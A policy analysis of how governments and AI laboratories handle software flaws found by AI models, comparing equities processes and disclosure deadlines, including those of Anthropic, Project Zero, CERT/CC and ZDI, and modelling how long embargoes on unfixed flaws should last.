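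Confidentiality terms could remove these flaws from review altogether. The order makes access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", presumably to protect the developer's trade secrets. If an agreement treats everything the model produces as confidential, an agency could argue that it may not disclose a flaw the model found, and the charter's exception for private agreements would then apply. That would leave the vendor, such as a power company's supplier, unaware of the flaw. The access agreement should therefore exclude flaws in other companies' products from the confidentiality terms and set a deadline for telling the vendor.

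Such testing has apparently found serious weaknesses already. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos could breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. Classified networks run a lot of commercial software, so a flaw found in one may also exist at a bank, but the agency that found it has reason to classify the whole episode. CSIS supports the 30-day review and wants it to be as transparent as possible to companies and the public, but so far the government has become less transparent. *Policy Pulse* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 public evaluations, was told after the order to stop publishing.

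Some people want the access for offence as well as defence. In April, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American AI company, because nobody knows which will be best at finding flaws next. It is reasonable for a hacking agency to want this, but it means that the testers and the potential users of a flaw may work in the same building. An agency that kept such a flaw secret would be gambling, though, because the laboratory's partners would get the same model within about a month and could find the flaw too.

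### Why governments keep flaws

*Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House official who oversaw the 2017 charter, defending keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A spy agency can use an unknown flaw to read a foreign hacking team's messages before the team attacks. The police can use one to open a suspect's encrypted phone, which many security experts prefer to a law forcing manufacturers to weaken encryption for everybody.

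In the best-known military case, the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by using four Windows zero-days to reach their controllers. An air strike would have been much less precise. But the worm also spread to computers in other countries, and Microsoft learned of the flaws only after researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Until then, the flaws had exposed every Windows user, including operators of the same kind of industrial controllers in the United States.

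Supporters of retention also point out that disclosing a flaw does not disarm a rival, who may be relying on different flaws. This is a good argument if two parties rarely find the same one. Joyce, however, gave a practical reason to doubt that agencies need zero-days. In a 2016 talk, when he ran the NSA's hacking unit, he said that other ways into a network, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that the owner has not fixed, are often easier and less risky. If so, the government could disclose more flaws than it does and lose access only to the best-defended targets. Joyce was most concerned about those targets in 2017, so the loss would be real, but it justifies keeping only a few flaws.

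### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The main evidence against retention is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June NotPetya, a more destructive attack that also used EternalBlue, hit banks and power companies in Ukraine before spreading around the world.

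In the NSA's defense, a fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but the victims had not installed it, and some might not have installed an earlier one either. However, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, for example, users would have had five years to update. New computers would have come with the corrected code, and there would have been no finished attack tool to steal. Microsoft was also lucky to have two months between the warning and the attack, because the thieves could have used EternalBlue quietly or published it before the NSA noticed the theft.

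An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks theft as well as discovery of the flaw by another party. A thief who steals the agency's collection gets working tools already tested against real targets. The defensive questions in the 2017 charter focus on whether an adversary will discover or acquire the flaw, and much less on whether the agency can keep its own tools safe. For software in critical infrastructure, the board should assume that an agency will eventually lose control of anything it keeps for years.

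### What AI does to the value of a secret

Keeping a flaw secret used to be safer, partly because flaws tended to stay secret for years. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which examined flaws that a private seller had offered to the US government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before somebody reported them or the product's vendor removed them by accident.

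That estimate dates from a time when people did the searching. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. An intelligence agency now has to expect that a defender's model, or a rival's, will find many of the flaws it keeps secret. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking models out of the wrong hands. If that interpretation is right, the agencies have weakened their own case for keeping flaws secret.

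Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how the pool of usable flaws could shrink as defenders find and fix more of them. Agencies might then value the remaining flaws more and resist disclosing them more strongly. But agencies can use the same models as defenders to look for replacements. Losing a flaw matters less to an agency if it can find another in a week, and keeping one secret puts the public at greater risk if a criminal can find it just as fast. Both changes favour disclosure as long as models keep finding new flaws.

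Melissa Hathaway, who led a review of US cyber policy for President Obama, argues for urgency in an article whose abstract Schneier published in June. She sees a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests now that both the United States and China have AI that finds flaws, and she thinks disclosure must become a joint effort by governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to fix flaws before adversaries use them. One reader commented on Schneier's site that the article gives defenders 12 to 24 months without explaining where the figure comes from. If the figure is even roughly right, a flaw that the VEP's board withholds until its next annual review could stay secret for half of that time or more.

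In September, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser Michael Daniel and the researcher Jason Healey also called for the process to change, arguing in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the coming flood of AI-found flaws demands a new approach to retaining them. Healey had earlier warned in comments to Zero Day that the Trump administration might change the process in the other direction and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. It could do so without Congress, because the VEP is a policy, not a law. The statute only requires an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days of significantly changing how it decides which flaws to submit.

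AI companies now make some comparable decisions. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt to build a private version of the equities process, in a discussion with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic. The comparison fits decisions about who gets early warning but not decisions about retention, because Anthropic has no intelligence operation that would benefit from leaving a flaw open.

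### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. Like the American process, it presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a board that someone from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) usually chairs, and the hardest cases can go to the Foreign Secretary. Having the NCSC chair the board is a useful safeguard because its job is defence, but the safeguard is weaker than it seems because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides outside oversight that the American process lacks.

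The British process exempts flaws in products that the vendor no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody will fix them. The exemption suits infrastructure poorly, because unsupported equipment can run for decades and an operator that knew about a flaw could at least disconnect the device. GCHQ wrote the process five years before Britain set up its AI Security Institute, and does not appear to have published anything on whether the process covers flaws the institute finds while testing models.

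Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually before a fix exists. The rules also bar researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
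| Flaws covered | New flaws that the government learns of and the vendor does not know about | Flaws that the intelligence agencies find | Flaws that companies learn of in their own products |
| Published default | Tell the vendor | Tell the vendor | The vendor tells the state within 48 hours |
| Who decides on government use | Board of ten departments and agencies | Technical panel, then a board at GCHQ | No published process |
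| Review of flaws kept secret | Every year | At least every year | No published process |

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see these reports. *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), traced how the ministry shares them with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In its *Digital Defense Report* (2022), Microsoft noted that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days in the first year of the rules, and judged the rules a likely cause. That inference is weaker, since the hackers may simply have improved. Neither publication followed a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

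Companies have reason to take the reporting seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw and reported it to the open-source maintainers, as disclosure norms recommend. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for failing to tell the government promptly.

The Chinese rules can affect an American laboratory that has no dealings with China. Many makers of industrial equipment sell there, and some of them may have to pass a laboratory's report to the ministry within two days of receiving it. The laboratory still has to tell the vendor, because otherwise nobody would write the fix. It can ask about the vendor's reporting duties before sending technical details, and leave the working attack out of the first report. If the vendor has to tell the ministry, the laboratory should assume that a foreign intelligence service knows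 about the flaw from that day, and press for a workaround that operators can use until the fix is ready.

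## The deadlines now in force, compared on one calendar

Few laws require a laboratory to warn a vendor, so when an unexploited flaw becomes public depends mostly on who found it. Two of the best-known finders changed their rules in November 2026. Project Zero dropped its 90+30 rule on 13 November, and Anthropic announced much shorter limits for 2027 on 16 November. Both said AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo.

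### What each finder has published

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies its new limits to reports sent from 1 January 2027 and keeps the old limits for earlier ones.

| | Reported by 31 December 2026 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaw of critical or high severity | Public after 90 days | Public after 30 days |
| Any other unfixed flaw | Public after 90 days | Public after 45 days |
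| Maintainer does not answer | Anthropic contacts a coordinator after 30 days | After 15 days |
| Vendor releases a fix | Full technical details 45 days later | 30 days later |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic can also adjust a deadline for unusually complex repairs, and says it will agree on a separate schedule with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

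If Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 31 December 2026, the maintainer has until 31 March 2027, but if the report goes out a day later, the maintainer has only until 31 January.

These limits are targets, and Anthropic has not always kept to the old one. Some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the old 90-day limit without publication by 16 November, when the company began giving their maintainers 30 days' notice. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the new limits exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed, and that Anthropic has not said which deadline those follow. This gap could be large, since Anthropic sent most of its reports up to early November without a check by the outside firms.

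Project Zero's new rule is much simpler. It publishes a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this "Full X". X is 90 for now, drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The 14-day grace period has gone, and so have the 30 days that users used to get after a fix. Three exceptions remain:

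- Flaws under active exploitation follow Google's company-wide rule, which allows 7 days.
- If someone else has already published the details, Project Zero may publish too.
- A vendor can ask for its flaw to become public early.

Project Zero will still make rare exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown. By July 2025, it had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 reports, and those 10 came from five cases. Spectre and Meltdown got 216 days, and a group of flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems got between 136 and 174 days.

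Google's company-wide policy still has a 90-day limit with the 14-day grace period. If the deadline falls on a weekend or a US public holiday, Google moves it to the next working day.

OpenAI has not committed to any disclosure deadlines. Its September 2025 policy still seems to be current. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, the vendor is unreachable or not acting diligently, the law requires it, or publication is essential to protect people, property or the public interest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, before the details came out in October 2026. Under Anthropic's new limit, flaws that serious would have been due for publication about halfway through those two months.

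The coordinator CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, with or without a fix, though it will negotiate. Its policy counts from the first report, while its guidance for vendors counts from its first attempt to contact them, so the two dates can differ slightly. Before publication, CERT/CC may warn critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* answers only "It depends" to the question of whether 45 days, 90 days or even three years is the right length in general.

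AFCEA's *CISA’s Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists five steps in CISA's process, from collecting reports to notifying users, but gives no number of days for any of them. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides from the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group for electric-vehicle charging, outlines a process that ends with an advisory on CISA's website. The people setting the deadline in that process allow time to roll out the fix, which is sensible for roadside equipment.

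The longest standard limit is 120 days, used by both VulnCheck and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme run by the security company TrendAI that acquires flaws and reports them to vendors. ZDI's *Disclosure Policy* gives this limit to vendors that respond. If a vendor then has neither a fix nor a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. ZDI's limit used to be 180 days, and its *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* credits the cut with helping vendors fix flaws faster.

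During the embargo, ZDI can send TrendAI customers filters that block attacks, and VulnCheck can give its customers details of the flaw. A bank that subscribes could therefore have protection months before a water utility that doesn't.

### One flaw, reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on Monday 1 March 2027. The table gives the date the flaw would become public under each policy in four situations: the vendor answers but produces no fix, the vendor releases a fix on day 24 (25 March), the maintainer never answers, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw when the finder reports it.

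| Policy | No fix | Fix on 25 March | Silent maintainer | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31 March, or 14 April if extended | Some details from 25 March, full details on 24 April | 31 March, with a coordinator involved from 16 March | 8 March, or 15 March if extended |
| Project Zero | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | 8 March |
| Rest of Google | 1 June | 25 March | 1 June | 8 March |
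| CERT/CC | 15 April | 15 April | 15 April | Probably before 15 April |
| ZDI | 29 June | No set date | From 22 March | No separate limit |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date | No set date | No set date |

The table lists Google's deadline as 1 June because the 90 days would end on Sunday 30 May, and Monday 31 May is a public holiday in the United States.

If no fix is released, the same flaw could become public on 31 March or on 29 June, depending only on who found it. The vendor can at least read the finder's policy on the day the report arrives, but an operator can't plan for either date because it doesn't know the flaw exists, let alone who reported it.

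It is less clear how much Anthropic would publish on 31 March. The company aims to share "details" at the deadline or when a fix comes out, whichever is earlier, and "full technical details" 30 days after a fix. It doesn't define the difference or say when it would publish full details if no fix appears. This matters for a flaw in a substation controller because the utility needs a workaround, not steps for reproducing the flaw. ZDI's promise of a limited advisory is more reassuring.

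The fix on day 24 has no effect on Project Zero's date. If a vendor releases its fix on day *t*, operators have

*X* − *t*

days to install it before the details come out. With *X* at 60, a fix on day 24 leaves them 36 days, six more than Anthropic's policy does. A fix on day 58 would leave them two. For a flaw reported after the limit drops to 30 days in January 2028, the fix on day 24 would leave only six. Project Zero accepts this because it believes attackers can now work out a flaw from the fix almost at once. Anthropic's 30 days start when the fix comes out, so a slow vendor doesn't use up the operators' time. That is the better arrangement for a utility that has to wait for a maintenance shutdown, provided the fix itself hasn't already given the flaw away.

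Vendors will also have to fix flaws much faster. Google Project Zero's public list of reports, as updated on 3 November 2026, gives repair times for 57 fixes. Of these, 36 took 60 days or less, including 19 that took 30 days or less. At those speeds, two-thirds of the flaws would have become public before they were fixed under the 2028 rule, though the vendors were working to a 90-day limit and some would surely have moved sooner under a shorter one. Most of the flaws were in phones, operating systems and media software, whose makers release updates far more often than makers of grid equipment usually do.

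The order changes if a maintainer doesn't respond. ZDI tries again after five business days, may turn to an intermediary after another five, and can publish 15 business days after its first attempt. That is 99 days before its usual deadline, and could make ZDI the first on the list to publish, although it gives vendors that respond the most time. Project Zero's deadline stays the same whether or not the maintainer responds.

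Anthropic would bring in a coordinator on 16 March and still aim to publish on 31 March, leaving the coordinator 15 days to find the maintainer, explain the flaw and get a fix written. If the coordinator were CERT/CC, its own 45-day period would normally end on 30 April, a month after Anthropic's target date. The two would have to agree on a date, and neither has published a rule for whose date prevails. For software in power stations, contacting the coordinator on the first day would be better, since a maintainer who ignores an email from an AI company may well answer one from CERT/CC.

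The policies agree most closely when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Anthropic and Google both allow seven days. Google admits that this may be too short for some vendors to update their products, but considers it long enough to publish advice, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. A vendor can meet Google's deadline by publishing such advice, and can meet Anthropic's target with a fix or another form of protection. This flexibility suits infrastructure well, because a utility can often disconnect a device long before it can update it. CERT/CC says only that exploitation will probably shorten the wait. ZDI mentions exploitation only in its rule for faulty fixes, which gives the vendor 30 days to produce another fix if the flaw is critical and attacks have begun or are imminent.

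### Which dates depend on the vendor

| Policy | Does severity matter? | Does a fix matter? | Does the vendor's cooperation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: 30 or 45 days | Yes | Yes: progress can earn an extension |
| Project Zero | No | No | Only if the vendor wants earlier publication |
| CERT/CC | Sometimes, for very serious or trivial flaws | No | Yes: the date is negotiable |
| ZDI | Only after a faulty fix | Yes | Yes: silence can bring publication forward |
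| OpenAI | Possibly, if the parties disagree about it | Not stated | Yes: OpenAI usually wants consent |

Project Zero's policy is the only one in the table that normally needs no negotiation. A program could calculate the deadline from the day of the report, which Silvanovich gives as one of the aims. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to argue about each one.

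Much of the arguing was about whether a flaw was fixed, and Project Zero and the vendor often went back and forth several times before they agreed. Silvanovich expects this to get harder as vendors try other remedies, such as temporarily disabling the faulty part of a program. Her team will still record whether a fix exists and say so if it doesn't, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. The same problem would come up constantly in infrastructure. If a manufacturer tells utilities to block a network port and promises new software next year, people could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is fixed.

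Anthropic leaves far more decisions to its staff, who must judge whether a vendor is "making progress", whether evidence of exploitation is credible, and whether a repair is complex enough to deserve more time. The company sends thousands of reports, so these judgements will take a lot of time, and the overdue reports suggest that it already struggles to apply its current limit. Vendors therefore have some reason to doubt that Anthropic will keep to its deadlines as reliably as Project Zero does.

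A fixed date is reliable, but it takes no account of a vendor that is three days from finishing a fix. Under the old rules, vendors fixed 238 flaws within the grace period, about 12% of those that were eligible for it. Such flaws would now become public with no fix available. A browser maker can probably work faster to meet the deadline, but a company that has to test a controller on real equipment may not be able to. For that kind of product, Anthropic's extension seems worth the extra negotiation.

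### Whether severity should change the date

Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because a flaw's severity affects how much harm attackers can do with it, not how likely they are to find it. The team also reports only flaws it considers substantial. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably leave some minor bugs unfixed, but thinks that decision concerns the risk to their own users and shouldn't change the publication date.

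A small calculation supports her. Say that a flaw has severity *S*. Each day it stays secret and unfixed costs users *S* × *a* on average, because an attacker may find it independently. Each day it is public and unfixed costs them *S* × *b*. If the flaw spends *d* days under embargo and then *u* days in public before a fix, the total is

*S* × (*ad* + *bu*)

A higher *S* increases the harm from every possible disclosure date by the same proportion, so the best date stays the same. A more severe flaw is more dangerous both to keep secret and to publish.

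The result assumes that the vendor works at the same speed whatever the deadline. But when maintainers have forty reports and time to fix ten, a shorter deadline for severe flaws helps them decide which to fix first. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain why there are two limits, but this is probably the best reason. It also addresses a concern vendors raised with Project Zero, that a strict deadline can push them to fix the flaws that have one before worse flaws that don't. Anthropic has more need of two limits than Project Zero does, because it reports flaws of every severity while Project Zero filters out minor bugs first.

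Two limits require someone to decide which flaws are severe, and people disagree a lot about that. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating. If maintainers keep rating flaws as far below Claude's ratings as Garrity found, around two-fifths of Anthropic's reports would move from the 30-day limit to the 45-day one. Maintainers could also lower a rating just to gain time, but they would gain only 15 days, and a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 extra days without arguing about severity.

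A more serious drawback is that the worst flaws become public first. This is worthwhile if the shorter limit gets them fixed sooner. But vendors of industrial equipment will often be unable to meet either limit, and then a critical flaw is published two weeks earlier than a moderate one, which leaves the utility worse off. Severity should guide what maintainers fix first, but it is a poor reason to publish an unfixed flaw sooner when nobody can speed up the repair.

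### Announcing that a report exists

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also publicly announced each report within about a week of contacting the vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but includes nothing about the flaw itself. Willis introduced this as a trial, and it appears to be continuing under Full X. For the flaw reported on 1 March 2027, the notice would appear around 8 March, more than seven weeks before the details.

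The notice is meant for companies that build someone else's component into their own products. If they know that a fix is coming, they can ask the supplier about it and prepare to pass it on. They have few other ways to find out, since Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with organisations that a flaw affects, having seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. A maker of grid controllers that uses a listed component, for example, could reserve time to test the update.

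Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the pressure on vendors but objected that a notice without any indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Project Zero's list is some evidence against the second objection. On 3 November 2026 it included six reports of flaws that were still unfixed after their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Two had been open since 17 March. Google is evidently willing to embarrass itself, but its researchers also choose which products to examine, and 33 of the 44 reports still within their deadline were about Apple's. The panic objection is harder to dismiss for infrastructure, because a local newspaper could turn a notice about a minor bug into a story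 about an unsafe water supply.

The notices could also help attackers. Willis answered that each one is "an alert, not a blueprint". All complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that Windows has another. This argument is convincing for a single notice about a large and heavily studied product, but less convincing for a whole list of notices. Of the 44 open reports, 25 named Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes picture files, which is a strong hint about where to search.

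The argument is weakest for a product that few people have examined. An attacker might not think an obscure pump controller worth a week of searching until a notice shows that the search would succeed.

Anthropic's public ledger shows a reported flaw's severity but hides the project's name during the embargo. This gives little help to attackers or to operators, who can't prepare for an update without knowing which product it is for. A private notice through a body such as the E-ISAC could include both the product and the severity.

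## How long an embargo should last

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Every extra week gives the vendor more time to write a fix and attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Publishing the details warns operators and pushes a slow vendor to act, but it also informs every attacker at once. The right length depends on how often other people find the same flaw, how much a deadline speeds up vendors, and how long operators take to install a fix.

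### The chance of a second discovery

Suppose that other people independently find a particular flaw at a steady average rate, λ. The chance that at least one of them has found it within a time *t* is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. If other people find 15% of flaws within a year, λ is about 0.16 per year, and the chance of a second discovery is about 3.9% in 90 days and 1.3% in 30 days. A finder that cut its embargo from 90 days to 30 would therefore prevent a second discovery before publication for about 26 flaws in every thousand. That would be a poor bargain if the shorter deadline left 50 more of them public with no fix.

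If AI raised the yearly figure to 90%, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 43% in 90 days and 17% in 30. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would then make a difference for about 260 flaws in every thousand. The case for short embargoes depends heavily on which yearly figure is closer to the truth.

The formula simplifies by counting every second finder, including one who reports the flaw to the vendor and does no harm. It also assumes that λ stays the same from day to day, but the real rate probably jumps when a new AI model comes out. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find is fairly safe until the public gets a comparable model, and much less safe afterwards. In July 2026, the models that anyone can download were only four to five months behind the closed ones, so a 120-day embargo could use up most of that lead.

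### What two studies found in 2017

Ablon and Bogart (2017) also measured rediscovery in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study behind the seven-year lifespan for secret flaws. They examined more than 200 zero-day exploits (working attacks) collected between 2002 and 2016, and estimated that after a year other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. The share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. Although the exploits lasted seven years on average, roughly a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

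Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured only how often flaws became public. The study would not have counted a criminal group finding one of these flaws and quietly using it, which is the most important case for a finder choosing an embargo.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used bug reports for 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. At least two different parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample had only 57 flaws.

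Older accounts, such as Naked Security's, give 15% to 20% a year. That range comes from the first version of the paper, whose data mistakenly included some repeat reports from the same person and some that Google's testing software generated.

| | About 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled exploits | No figure | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
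| The formula, at 15% a year | 1.3% | 3.9% | 15% |

After 90 days, the share for stockpiled exploits was less than a tenth of Chrome's. The exploits came from a private group whose flaws may have been harder to find than most, while thousands of people search Chrome and Android, often for rewards. A flaw that an AI laboratory finds in a popular open-source library is probably more like the Chrome flaws. Neither study provides much evidence about an obscure pump controller, which few people outside its manufacturer may have examined.

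Bug reports probably understate rediscovery too. Criminals don't file them, and honest finders have little reason to once a fix is out. Some projects also fail to record a second report. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. A few errors inflate the count, as when a bounty hunter submits the same flaw under several names, but Herr and colleagues expect their figures to be low overall.

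### Early discoveries

For Chrome, 68% of the rediscoveries that happened within a year came in the first month, compared with less than a tenth if they had come at a steady rate. This weakens the case for shorter embargoes. If rediscoveries came at a steady rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent two-thirds of those that occur during the embargo. On Chrome's figures it would prevent only about a quarter, because most of them have already happened by day 30.

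Part of this pattern may come from the study's method. Reports of a flaw mostly stop when its fix appears, so if vendors fix many flaws within a few weeks, later rediscoveries go uncounted. But some flaws are also much easier to find than others, which is a good reason to expect the pattern anyway. Suppose one flaw in ten is easy, and other people find each of these at an average rate of once a month, but find only 2% of the rest in a year. The share with a second finder would then be about 6.4% after 30 days and 9.9% after 90, close to the real figures for Chrome. A flaw that has stayed secret for two months is probably one of the difficult ones, so a third month of secrecy adds less risk than the first did.

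Before setting a disclosure date, an AI laboratory may be able to judge how hard a flaw is to find by checking whether older or publicly downloadable models find it in the same code. If they do, attackers can probably find it too, and a long embargo offers little protection. If only the laboratory's unreleased model finds it, and only occasionally, giving the vendor extra time is safer. None of the main published policies bases the deadline on such a test.

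Severity is a worse guide. Project Zero treats it as irrelevant to the chance of rediscovery, but figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest that the most severe flaws may be slightly less likely to be rediscovered. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of them, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of flaws in the next two of Bugcrowd's five tiers. Bounty hunters are not typical attackers, so the difference may not hold more widely. If it does, the worst flaws stay secret a little longer than the others, which does not support Anthropic's plan to publish them first.

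### What is known about rediscovery by AI

When Anthropic announced its new deadlines, it wrote that a 90-day limit made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, and that it is now "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve. According to Silvanovich, a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year. Neither announcement includes a rediscovery rate for any year, so readers can't tell how much the rate has risen.

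Other evidence from 2026 supports the direction of the claim but doesn't establish the number. Garrity identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests real overlap. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many findings he compared and how long each had waited. Anthropic has also found many of the same flaws more than once. Herr and colleagues would not have counted these repeats as rediscoveries, because the same party found the flaws each time, but the repeats suggest that another user of the same model could find the same flaws.

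There is less evidence about attackers. In June, Google vice-president Sandra Joyce told Congress that her team had confirmed one case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google and the vendor got the flaw fixed first. Joyce expected that attackers were already using other such exploits. One confirmed case is too few to show that attackers often find the flaws defenders are keeping secret, but there may be more cases, since attackers try to hide their zero-days and the testimony is six months old.

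AI has more clearly shortened the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack. This step took a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data. At that pace, a criminal had to find a flaw in roughly the first eight days of a 30-day embargo to have an attack ready before it ended. GPT-6 Astra needed 41 hours for its browser attack. With that kind of help, a criminal who finds the flaw on day 25 can still attack before the embargo ends.

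Rediscovery has very likely increased, but the published figures don't establish that it has increased enough to justify cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30. Anthropic could help settle this with records it already keeps. Without revealing anything about individual flaws, it could publish the share of each month's reports that an unconnected party had also reported or fixed within 30 days and within 90.

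### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Open-source vendors were quicker than others, and vendors of all kinds responded faster to severe flaws.

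This result can be used to estimate when publishing an unfixed flaw does more good than harm. Let *a* be the expected harm from each day that the flaw is secret and unfixed, and *b* the expected harm from each day that it is public and unfixed. If the vendor would take another *u* days on average in secret, and publication multiplies its chance of finishing by 2.5 throughout, the average wait falls to 0.4*u*. Publishing is better if

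0.4*bu* < *au*, or *b* < 2.5*a*

Publishing reduces the total danger only if each day with the flaw public (*b*) is less than two and a half times as dangerous as each day with it secret (*a*). For a flaw that hardly anyone could have found, *b* may be a hundred times *a*, and publishing would be reckless. But if many attackers can find the flaw with an AI model, *a* is much closer to *b*, because publishing gives them little they couldn't already get. More frequent rediscovery therefore supports shorter deadlines, provided that the vendor can respond to the pressure.

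Much of a deadline's benefit comes before it expires, when the threat of publication prompts the vendor to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a game in which a public body sets the length of the embargo and the vendor then decides when to release its fix. Without intervention, the vendor usually releases the fix later than would be best for society, because users suffer much of the damage. The public body can correct for this by shortening the embargo.

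Two extensions of the model are relevant to infrastructure. In the first, a longer embargo does not always produce a better fix, so a manufacturer can't assume that extra months will make its update safer for a power station. In the second, some users can protect themselves with a workaround once the flaw is published, so the best embargo is shorter. But a shorter embargo can leave the other users worse off, such as a small water utility that can't disconnect the affected device when its larger neighbour can.

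The evidence on vendors' speed is old, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to AI-found flaws. When one flaw became public in the 2000s, a vendor could fix it before the ones that were still secret. A maintainer who receives reports of forty AI-found flaws, all with the same 30-day deadline, has no others to put off. Publishing all forty will not make the maintainer two and a half times as fast unless somebody also provides more people or better tools.

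### Objections to a sudden cut

Before changing its policy, Project Zero asked the vendors that receive most of its reports for their views. According to Silvanovich, their main concern was that immediately shortening the deadline would expose users to public, unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that staff would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious flaws without them. If the deadline was too short for some vendors to meet, those vendors might stop trying.

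The last concern is the strongest argument against a single large cut. A vendor that usually takes 100 days may rearrange its work to meet a 90-day deadline. If the deadline is 30 days, it may decide that it cannot meet it and prepare a public statement instead. The finder would then lose much of the benefit of a deadline and still expose users.

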